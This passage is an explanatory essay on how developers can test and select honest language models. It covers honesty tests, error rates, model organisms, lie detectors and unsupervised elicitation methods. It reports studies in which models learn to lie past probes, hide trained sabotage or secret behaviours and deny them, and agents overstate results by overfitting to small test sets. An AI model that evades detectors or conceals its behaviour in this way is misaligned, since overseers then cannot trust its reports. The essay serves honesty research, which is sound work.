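The developers could instead use the test in training, by penalising a model whenever it fails. MacDermott assumed that the test is easy to get round, so that a small change to the weights of any dishonest model that fails would produce a dishonest model that passes. Training makes small changes to the weights to reduce the penalty. If the smallest change that reduces it leaves the model dishonest, training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, s and f are both close to 1, and the chance that a passing model is honest falls back to the base rate of 10 per cent.

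In the French case, a labeller imitator that takes *C'est du joli !* for praise would lose marks. It could avoid this by learning that expression and the others in the test as exceptions, while still reading every other sentence as a person with a dictionary would.

MacDermott acknowledged that this is not a mathematical result, because nobody can be sure how a penalty will change training. But the 50 per cent figure for rejection does follow from the assumptions. When developers discard a model and start again without using anything they learned from the test, the next candidate comes from the same population, so the test's error rates still apply.

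In the example of the passer-by who gets a French sentence from ChatGPT, Bob advertised his reward. Alice instead stops people in the street, who have had no reason to prepare, and asks them to translate the phrase. If one passer-by in ten speaks French, Bob gives his million pounds to a French speaker about one time in ten. Alice nearly always gives hers to a French speaker, because few other people could translate the phrase on the spot.

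Developers seldom behave exactly like Alice. They tend to keep the highest-scoring model and use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which brings back some of the pressure that a penalty would apply.

### When candidates succeed or fail together

The calculation assumes that each new candidate has an independent 10 per cent chance of being honest. One reader of MacDermott's post objected that alignment methods are likely to succeed or fail together. The problem may be easy enough that many methods work, or so hard that almost none do. Candidates for an honesty test have even more in common if they share a base model, labels and developers.

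In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every candidate is honest and a 90 per cent chance that none is. If 1,000 developers separately faced this situation and each retrained until a candidate passed the same test, 100 of them would have only honest candidates and the other 900 would have no honest ones.

| Attempt | Developers who accept an honest model | Developers who accept a dishonest model | Chance that a model accepted now is honest |
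|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Second | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| Third | 0.9 | 72.9 | 1.2% |
| All later attempts | 0.1 | 656.1 | Under 0.02% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 10% |

At the first attempt nothing has changed. But 90 of the 100 fortunate developers stop there, while 810 of the 900 unfortunate ones carry on. A failure is nine times as likely if no candidate is honest, so each failure divides the odds by 9:

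odds of honesty for a pass after k failures = (1/9) × (1/9)ᵏ × 9 = (1/9)ᵏ.

With k = 0, 1 and 2, this gives 1 to 1, 1 to 9 and 1 to 81, as in the table. If all developers keep training until they accept a model, the procedure gives an honest model in 10 per cent of cases. That is the same share as with no test, but the developers have paid for many training runs.

Even this assumes that the test's errors are independent from one candidate to the next. If the dishonest candidates are all dishonest in the same way, they would probably all fail or all pass, and retraining would repeat the first result.

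Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a fifth of the candidates are honest and a 50 per cent chance that none are. The average base rate is still 10 per cent, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50 per cent chance of being honest. A model found by retraining until one passes has about a 35 per cent chance. MacDermott agreed that testing matters only when some methods work and others don't, but doubted that every method would work even if alignment were easy, so a test would still be useful.

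Developers therefore need to know how many candidates failed before one passed, and so does anyone outside the company who relies on the test. A model that passed on the first attempt can deserve a very different level of trust from one that passed on the twentieth, even if their scores are identical.

In principle, the developers could use the share of candidates that pass to learn whether their training produces any honest ones. With the original figures, 18 per cent pass if a tenth of candidates are honest, and 10 per cent pass if none are. But it takes about 56 candidates before that 8-point difference is twice the typical error. With five or ten large models, a developer couldn't tell a small share of honest candidates from none.

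### The case for training on the test after all

Another post on the same forum, written in reply to MacDermott, rejects the idea of a sharp line between training and validation. Ordinary training already rewards many things that tend to go with good behaviour, so there is no untouched population of candidates to protect. Bayes' rule also holds whatever the developers do:

odds of honesty after a pass, given a training method = odds of honesty under that method × s/f under that method.

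Training on the test will usually make s/f smaller, but it might also make honest candidates more common. The result depends on the product of s/f and how common honest candidates are. The table gives three possibilities, and the figures for the last are invented.

| What the developers do | Base rate | s | f | Chance that a passing model is honest | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the test for validation | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
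| Train on it, and dishonest models learn to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Train on it, and most models become honest | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |

In the last row, the test has become useless, but the developers are still better off because they need one training run instead of between five and six.

The reply also disputes how much follows from MacDermott's assumption that dishonest models that fail are close to dishonest models that pass. Honest models may be close by as well. The rest of the training also matters, because a penalty of one unit won't change much if the ordinary objective already favours one sort of model by ten units. A penalty might push a model towards honesty and leave it there if applied early, while the model is still too weak to predict what its graders want, but the same penalty applied late would only teach it to pass.

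The general point is correct, since nothing in probability theory makes validation better than training. But a developer who trains on the test can't tell the second row of the table from the third, because every model passes in both and the test was the means of telling honest models from dishonest ones. A test loses value as a measurement once developers train on it, a point accepted in the reply. MacDermott's approach may produce fewer honest models, but it gives the developer an estimate of how likely the accepted model is to be honest.

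Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found evidence for both sides. They trained small Llama models on the preferences of simulated labellers, who preferred lies to true answers unless a probe caught the lie. When the models learned by reinforcement from their own attempts, a probe that caught more than about 90 per cent of lies led to mostly honest models. A probe that caught fewer than about 70 per cent led to models that lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers, and nearly all of those lies got past the probe. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers instead lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic levels of detection.

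Training on a test can work, but it can also fail about as badly as MacDermott feared. The set-up was harsh because the labels rewarded any lie that went undetected, though it was made more lenient by starting with Llama, which its developers had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave recommend extra monitoring, kept out of training, to check whether a model has adapted to the probe.

Developers with several kinds of hard question could therefore compromise by training on some kinds, if they think this will make honest candidates more common, and holding back the others. In the French case, they might train on questions about irony and hold back questions about regional slang. The held-back kinds should be as unlike the training questions as possible, since a model that has learned to please graders in training may also please the graders of the held-back questions.

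### Measuring how often a test is wrong

The figures of 90 and 10 per cent were assumptions. To estimate s and f for a real test, developers need some models they know to be honest and others they know to be dishonest. They can train dishonest ones on purpose, which researchers call model organisms. In the French case, developers could train one group of models on English readers' answers about tone, including their misreadings, and another group on bilingual speakers' answers. They would then give both groups a new set of tone questions and count how many models in each group pass.

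Each model counts only once in this estimate, however many questions it answers. Suppose that developers make 20 dishonest models and all 20 fail. The true value of f could still be 14 per cent, because at that rate all 20 would fail about one time in twenty. With that value, a base rate of 10 per cent and an s of 90 per cent, a model that passes has only a 42 per cent chance of being honest. To be similarly confident that f is below 10 per cent, developers would need 29 dishonest models that all fail, and for 1 per cent they would need about 300.

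The models should also differ in how dishonest they are. One that gives the labellers' answer to every hard question is easy to catch. One that does so on 5 per cent of hard questions has about a 92 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a test of 50. But an honest model will also get a few wrong, so a single bad answer can't be enough to reject a candidate.

An audit needs to include harmless models to measure false alarms as well as misses. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two ordinary models in a blind audit. Five models are far too few to give a rate for either error, and Anthropic didn't train the first three to hide their sabotage.

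The answer can change greatly depending on how the developers make their dishonest models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or inventing citations. They had an AI agent question each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They taught some models their behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations, and trained them not to confess using either a milder or a stronger method. Averaged over its tools, the agent succeeded 51 per cent of the time with the easiest combination (documents and the milder method) and 22 per cent with the hardest (conversations and the stronger method).

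If every miss counted as a pass, f would be 49 per cent for one group and 78 per cent for the other. With the same base rate and s as before, a model that passed would have a 17 per cent chance of being honest if the developers had measured the test on the first group, and an 11 per cent chance if they had used the second. These figures show how much an error rate can depend on how the models used to measure it were trained, but they are not realistic for a test on French, because finding a specific behaviour is harder than judging whether a model is honest.

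### Why deliberate failures may not resemble natural ones

A model that researchers trained to give false answers may not be dishonest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's behavior rather than its beliefs. The model may have learned a reflex, much as a stick insect misleads birds without planning to, or it may be playing a part. The training may also have changed its beliefs, so that its false answers are sincere.

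They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false for a purpose. A model that imitates its labellers need not have such a purpose, so it matters less here whether a false answer is a reflex. The problem about beliefs remains, because if the models trained on English readers' answers believe that *C'est du joli !* is praise, they are honest but wrong, and a test that rejects them measures ignorance rather than dishonesty.

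*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or hide something, and found only limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The honest comparison was also flawed, because the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind *AuditBench*, wrongly confessed to hidden goals and similar faults on 17 to 27 per cent of the yes-or-no questions it was asked.

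They then built 13 models with better evidence that each one believes what it denies. Each model reasons in writing about what it is hiding, such as the user's gender, and then denies it in its answer. The researchers also checked that the hidden belief affected the model's behaviour on tasks that didn't ask about it directly. They scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of true answers let through. Guessing scores 0.5. On models that were only told to lie in the prompt, the typical score was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the new models, the three detectors that don't use the written reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.65.

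These detectors judge single answers, but the drop would matter just as much in a test of whole models. If a test has equal rates of both errors and a balanced accuracy of 0.83, a positive result raises a prior probability of 10 per cent to about 35 per cent. At a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the probability rises only to 17 per cent, and at 0.50 it stays at 10 per cent. A developer who measured the test's accuracy on models told to lie, and then used it on models that had learned to lie, would be far too confident in the results.

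A fourth detector, which reads the models' written reasoning, still scored 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying, which favoured this detector. They point out that, in general, researchers can't show that a model is lying without somehow detecting the lie. Their collections therefore leave out lies that nobody can detect, and the measured value of f will tend to be too low.

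Another option is to use lies that models tell without special training. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on half of the types of lie in the collection that Anthropic built by putting models under pressure. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on those types and between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, so an error rate measured on one type of lie is evidence about that type and perhaps closely related ones. When another AI model reviewed the labels with full information about each case, it changed about a quarter of them, so some of the supposed lies were probably confusion.

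Chinese language models are closer to natural imitators. Their developers trained them to give approved answers on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, not to serve as test subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about such topics. The models usually gave false or evasive answers but sometimes gave correct ones, which suggests that they had the information. Asking a model whether its own answer was false caught false answers nearly as well as asking a comparable uncensored model. Natural failures may therefore sometimes be easier to catch than deliberate ones. But censorship covers a few well-known topics, and a model that has learned its labellers' misreadings of French might show no similar signs.

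Anthropic showed that simple probes could catch models it had trained to misbehave on a secret cue, but left open whether they would catch models that had become deceptive naturally. Until someone finds enough natural cases to check, the safest way to estimate f is probably to make dishonest models in several different ways, including training on labellers' real mistakes, and use the highest pass rate of any kind. If 10 per cent of one kind pass the test and 40 per cent of another do, using the higher figure lowers the estimated chance that a passing model is honest from 50 per cent to 20. Even 20 per cent is too high if training can produce dishonest models that pass as often as honest ones.

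## Choosing between models when no trusted answers exist

Developers can't count a model's mistakes on questions that no labeller can answer. They can still reject nonsensical answers and look for contradictions between answers, since both take less knowledge than answering correctly. Researchers have also built methods that extract answers from a model using consistency alone, without labels.

### Rejecting answers of the wrong kind

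English readers who can't judge the tone of a French letter still know what an answer about tone should look like. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano gives two possible replies to the question of whether the writer is angry or sad. If the model replies that *en colère* means "angry", the reader can reject the reply because it is a fact about vocabulary. If the model replies that the word *fin* suggests sadness more than anger, the reader can't tell whether this is right but can see that it answers the question. Christiano proposed training the model to give plausible answers about tone alongside correct answers about grammar and word meanings.

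One benefit is that the model learns what people are asking for. A model might have plenty of information about tone but not know what sort of reply people want, or how to match that information to words such as "bitter" and "resigned".

Labellers can also make the checks stricter. Christiano suggested comparing the claimed tone with the literal meaning of the words, and asking about the same construction in several contexts to see whether the descriptions agree. Each check rules out some ways of answering badly, and he thought that with enough checks only a few quite separate policies might remain, such as honest reporting and very convincing bluffing. Honest reporting might then be the easiest to learn, especially for a model that already has to get grammar and vocabulary right. He admitted that this was too optimistic if taken literally.

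Training for plausible answers has often produced answers that are plausible but wrong. The sceptic in the comments expected stricter checks to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, and expected the remaining errors to be harder to spot.

Christiano replied that the past failures came from weak checks. For example, nobody had asked a model several questions about the same text and compared the answers. The sceptic agreed that nobody had really tried, but still counted the many half-hearted attempts as evidence against the idea. The sceptic had put the chance that plausibility checks would work alone at under 1 per cent. Christiano was also unsure that these checks would be enough without the correct answers about other subjects, because many policies might pass them.

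They agreed on one weakness, which is that an answer can fit every known fact and still be wrong. Christiano added that when two answers conflict, training might remove the conflict by changing the correct one.

As with any other test, developers who want to use such checks for selection need to keep some of them out of training.

### Checking answers against each other

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, worked out how to find errors without knowing any correct answers. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup and a 40 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one figure is wrong, though nobody can tell which. In general, if f(x) is the model's answer to question x, the rule is

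P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

where P is a relation between the questions that people can verify, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must then have.

The researchers tested GPT-4, which is now obsolete, on forecasts. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2. They also tried telling the model to formulate the opposite question first and then answer both.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite |
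|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 58.8% | 68.6% |
| The number of people who have climbed Everest never falls (and similar cases) | 16.0% | Not tested |

The instruction reduced violations of the rule it addressed from 19 to 5 of 175 pairs, but did not help with the other rules. The two increases in violations were only five cases each, so they may be due to chance. Fluri and colleagues treat this as slight evidence that a model can improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general.

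Checks of this kind work even when the model is far better than the people testing it. Leela Chess Zero plays chess at a superhuman level. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning, so even a beginner can see that something is wrong if the program's evaluation changes substantially. In 0.09 per cent of 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced these failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

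Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might also catch lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. But an honest model can have inconsistent beliefs. GPT-4, for example, was presumably not lying about Everest. A model that imitates its labellers will be about as consistent as they are. If it always mistakes *C'est du joli !* for praise, it will give the same wrong answer however anyone words the question.

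The checks can expose an imitator only where the labellers' readings contradict each other. Suppose a speaker says *C'est du joli !* and then orders a child to clean up the mess. A labeller relying on a dictionary might read the first remark as pleased and the second as annoyed, and still say that the speaker's mood never changed. An imitator that gives all three answers contradicts itself.

Even then, passing a set of checks may be weak evidence of honesty. In an invented example, 10 per cent of models are honest reporters and the rest are imitators. If 95 per cent of the honest reporters and 60 per cent of the imitators pass, a model that passes has only a 15 per cent chance of being an honest reporter.

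### Searching a model's activations for consistent answers

Researchers can also use consistency to get answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels.

1. Write out each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
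2. Record the model's activations for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the final word no longer separates the two groups.
3. Use a probe to turn each version's activations into a probability that the statement is true.
4. Adjust the probe to make these probabilities consistent and confident.

For one question, if p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p₋ the probability for the "No" version, the loss to minimise is

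[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. The two terms add up to 0.25 when the probe outputs 0.5 for both probabilities, but only 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when it outputs 0.9 and 0.2.

The loss doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some correct answers, though they also describe a way to avoid needing them in principle. A few easy labelled questions would probably also be enough to choose the right interpretation.

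Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for probes trained on correct labels. When the researchers tried to mislead one model by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall.

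Burns and colleagues fitted each probe ten times from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss. This is a small case of choosing between candidates without trusted answers, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is an unreliable guide. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a loss of

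[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0,

which is as low as the loss can go. So a perfect score is compatible with reporting the truth, the number of letters or anything else.

The proof shows only that such probes can exist, and a real probe might never learn to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's verdict.

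In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without stating her opinion in each case. On questions about companies, almost half the probes learned her opinion and the rest mostly didn't, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Alice is much like a labeller, because her opinion is consistent and a model can predict it. The researchers expect that more sophisticated methods will also sometimes pick up a model's representation of what somebody else believes.

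### Finding labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger requirement: the answers should make sense as examples of one idea. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The score for a set of labels is

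U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, P is the model's probability, and α sets how much predictability counts against contradictions. The contradictions are simple ones, such as calling two different answers to one sum correct. Without them, the search might give every example the same label, which would be very predictable but useless.

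Nobody can try every combination of labels for thousands of examples, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example, or go back to an earlier one.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and take the one with the best score.
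5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks.

Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck with its random first labels. The chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 is about 82 per cent at the first step and about 21 per cent by the thousandth.

The table gives accuracy on new examples, using Llama 3 models.

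| Task | Fine-tuned on supplied labels | Internal coherence maximisation | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

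The supplied labels were correct answers, except for helpfulness, where one crowd worker labeled each example. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because the common answer to its questions is often wrong. However, the web contains many corrections of famous misconceptions, and Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that Llama had seen the questions.

Labels can be consistent without being accurate. Five people who labelled a sample of the blog posts never contradicted themselves, but were right only 60 per cent of the time.

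To show where the method fails, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem gives no special weight to the sun. The method finds a concept that is already prominent in the model. In the French case, that concept might be the letter's tone or the tone that someone with a dictionary would infer, and both give coherent labels.

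*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why coherence can nonetheless improve accuracy. When data leave several answers open, statisticians often prefer the simplest. The pretrained model's probabilities are the best practical measure of simplicity because the model has learned from the largest available sample of text. But that text includes people's mistakes, so a widespread mistake may also count as simple.

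The method also needs many examples in the prompt, so it doesn't work with long inputs, as Anthropic acknowledges. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared it with simpler methods in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. Unsupervised training matched training on correct labels with about 2,000 examples, but with about 30,000, correct labels gave a larger gain, probably because the model was then learning something new. The researchers also warn that such methods may fail where a consistent and prominent human belief is wrong.

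### Stress tests from 2026

Canavan and colleagues tested many of these methods under harder conditions. They assumed that developers have a pretrained model, a set of hard questions without labels, and a set of much easier questions with labels. The easy task was to pick the larger of two numbers. The researchers did have correct answers for the hard questions, which they used to measure performance and to train a few methods for comparison.

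They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which had to judge each statement without writing out any reasoning. These were the main methods:

| Method | How it works | Uses easy labels? | Uses hard questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Asks the model whether a statement is true | No | No |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Puts the model's own labels in the prompt, relabels, and repeats | No | Yes |
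| Contrast-consistent search | Trains a probe to be consistent and confident | No | Yes |
| Principal component | Finds the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most | No | Yes |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains on the number comparisons | Yes | No |
| Combined probe | Trains on the number comparisons and for consistency on the hard questions | Yes | Yes |

Bootstrapped prompting stood in for internal coherence maximisation, because it gives labels of similar accuracy and costs much less.

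The researchers first added features that might be more prominent than the truth. The model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt said "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy when the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, and within 2 points when they changed the tense. The researchers think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more prominent to the model.

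Even when the prompt explicitly asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

The next difficulty was unbalanced data. Developers looking for rare misbehaviour may have almost nothing but good examples, and without labels they can't know the proportions. The test used sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent, and some sequences downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75 for telling safe sequences from malicious ones, reaching 0.87 with the larger model. That probe doesn't use the training sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. With the smaller model it scored only 0.67, although contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

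These scores may slightly overstate the detectors' performance. A weaker AI wrote at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a detector might have scored well partly by recognising the writer.

Imbalance didn't always harm contrast-consistent search. On the mathematics problems, the method did about as well or better after training only on incorrect solutions, but significantly worse after training only on correct ones. The first result surprised the researchers because subtracting the average activations should remove much of the information about truth when all the solutions are incorrect.

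The last difficulty was questions with no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions. With G for the scores on mathematics and P for the scores on politics, their measure was

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²].

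It is near 1 if the political scores all lie close to the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every method that lacked correct labels for the hard questions scored below 0.6, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics.

A low figure can have two causes. Some methods had mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics, which increases the last term. Others treated opinions as facts. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers correct.

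Developers might be able to test candidate models on questions that they know have no correct answer. If a candidate confidently calls one political opinion a fact, for example, they have a reason to doubt its honesty.

### Weighting predictors by their score on easy questions

Canavan and colleagues hoped that even if the most prominent feature was the wrong one, some other predictor might have found the truth. They took 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or principal components, and combined their scores. In one version, each probe's weight depended on how well it did on the number comparisons. If aᵢ is the AUROC of probe i on those easy questions, its weight is

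wᵢ = e^((aᵢ − 0.5)/0.1) / Σⱼ e^((aⱼ − 0.5)/0.1),

and the combined score for a statement is the sum of each probe's score times its weight.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.8, and about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance. This is a soft form of selection, based on performance on the easy questions. The probes all read the same model, but they are candidates just as separately trained models would be. Replacing 0.1 with a much smaller number would give nearly all the weight to the best probe. At 0.1, a single probe with 0.9 among 127 at chance would get only 30 per cent of the total weight, so the others could still outweigh it.

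In another version, the researchers added the probes one at a time. They counted a probe positively if it agreed with the current combination on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise. This method needs no labels, but it could fail badly if most of the probes follow the professor.

Only the combinations built from principal components followed factual accuracy more than political leaning on the political statements. In a similar test on online comments, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but most methods, including these combinations, labelled toxicity, the more prominent feature. The principal components weighted by easy questions also did poorly on the mathematics in the mixture of mathematics and politics. No method, combined or not, did well on all three difficulties.

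A probe that tracks the truth except when an expert disagrees can score perfectly on the number comparisons, because no professor appears in them. It can then get a large weight and follow the professor on the mathematics. Developers could lower its weight by adding to the number comparisons a professor who is sometimes wrong, but this works only for distractions they think of in advance.

### Failures that nobody would notice

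The researchers discovered these failures because they had the correct answers, which developers wouldn't have in real use. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AIs that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. With no known cases to test it on, the method could fail undetected until the consequences were catastrophic. They recommend testing new methods on data with difficulties like these, but warn that even success there might not carry over to real tasks.

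Their results may be somewhat optimistic, because they used correct answers to choose which layer of the network to read and which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true". On the other hand, they didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, and some of the data were artificial, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics. They also didn't test more sophisticated kinds of consistency, or AIs that deliberately interfere with the methods. Current models are much more capable than Llama 3.1, but nobody has shown that this makes the truth more prominent in them than what an expert or a labeller believes.

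Developers could detect some of these failures without trusted answers. They could ask a candidate model the same hard question twice, with the professor supporting a different answer each time. An honest model's confidence might shift a little, because an expert's opinion is evidence, but a model that switches sides on question after question is probably following the professor.

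## What repeated search does to the test

Reusing test questions too often can mislead developers, even when they trust the answers. Whenever developers compare candidate models on the same questions, they favour those that happen to suit the questions, and they may start training new candidates in ways that suit them too. The model they choose then scores higher on the test than it would on new questions of the same kind.

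### The luckiest of twenty candidates

Suppose that 20 candidates are equally good, and that each would get 80 per cent of all possible tone questions right. Each takes a test of 200 questions. A single score will typically miss the true figure by

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.0283,

or 2.83 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle, so the top candidate will score about

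80 + 1.87 × 2.83 = 85.3 per cent.

Developers who pick this candidate and report its score will overstate its accuracy by about five points. They could have picked a candidate at random and got an equally good model. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of questions:

| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the top score, 200 questions | Average excess of the top score, 2,000 questions |
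|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 3 points | 1 point |
| 20 | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 7 points | 2.2 points |

These figures assume that the candidates' luck is independent. Candidates with the same base model tend to get the same questions wrong, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together without favouring any of them. If half the variance is shared in this way, the five-point excess falls to a little under four.

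The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points, equivalent on the site's scale to winning about 64 per cent of comparisons instead of half. Submitting several versions could raise the highest score even when the versions were identical.

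AI agents that do research make the same mistake. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an agent fine-tuned a model to follow instructions and measured it on 50 prompts, with a typical error of 7 points. One version scored 52 per cent, against 47 for the original model. When the agent switched to the full set of 541 prompts, every fine-tuned version scored worse than the original. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), agents developed a program for a card game. The best of many saved copies looked 1.2 to 2.1 points better on the random deals used to choose it, but was 0.7 points worse on new ones.

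In an honesty test, the risk of picking the wrong candidate because it got lucky depends on how well the questions separate the candidates. Suppose one honest reporter would get 85 per cent right in the long run and 19 candidates that imitate their labellers would get 80 per cent, because both kinds give the same answer to most questions. The honest reporter would have only about an even chance of coming top on 200 questions, but would almost always come top on 2,000. If the developers keep only the questions that ordinary labellers get wrong, a pure imitator could not plausibly match the honest reporter by luck. Luck matters more with candidates that imitate their labellers only some of the time.

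### Passing a mark, coming top and learning from the scores

Developers can use a score in three ways, and the test loses its value at a different rate in each.

They can set a pass mark in advance and accept any candidate that reaches it. With a mark of 85 per cent and 200 questions, a candidate whose true accuracy is 80 per cent passes about 4 per cent of the time. If the test's errors are independent, that chance is the same for the twentieth candidate as for the first, so the earlier calculation of how likely a passing model is to be honest still holds. But if all 20 candidates have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, at least one passes nearly 60 per cent of the time.

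Developers can instead choose the candidate with the highest score. This always selects a model, even when every candidate is an imitator, so developers lose the option of rejecting them all. The highest score also rises with the number of candidates, whether or not any of them is better. Requiring the top scorer to reach a fixed mark as well is safer, although its score is still inflated.

The last way is to let past scores guide the next attempt. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this is harder to correct for. Developers who fix their list of candidates before looking at the test can correct for the number of candidates. That correction fails when each candidate depends on earlier results, because the candidate then also depends on the test questions.

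An extreme example shows how much scores can reveal about a test's answers. If 200 people answer 200 yes-or-no questions by coin toss, the best answer sheet will score about 60 per cent by luck. Someone who sees all the scores can reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then take a majority vote of all 200 sheets on each question. The combined sheet will score about 79 per cent on the test but 50 per cent on new questions, because the original answers were random.

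Developers testing a French model might do this without meaning to. They notice that a candidate failed on *C'est du joli !*, add a few dozen ironic expressions to the training data, and try again, keeping the change if the next candidate does better. After 30 rounds, the training data contain a good deal of information about the test, even though they never included a test question. The scores then act much like the training penalty that MacDermott warned against.

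### How much harm reuse does in practice

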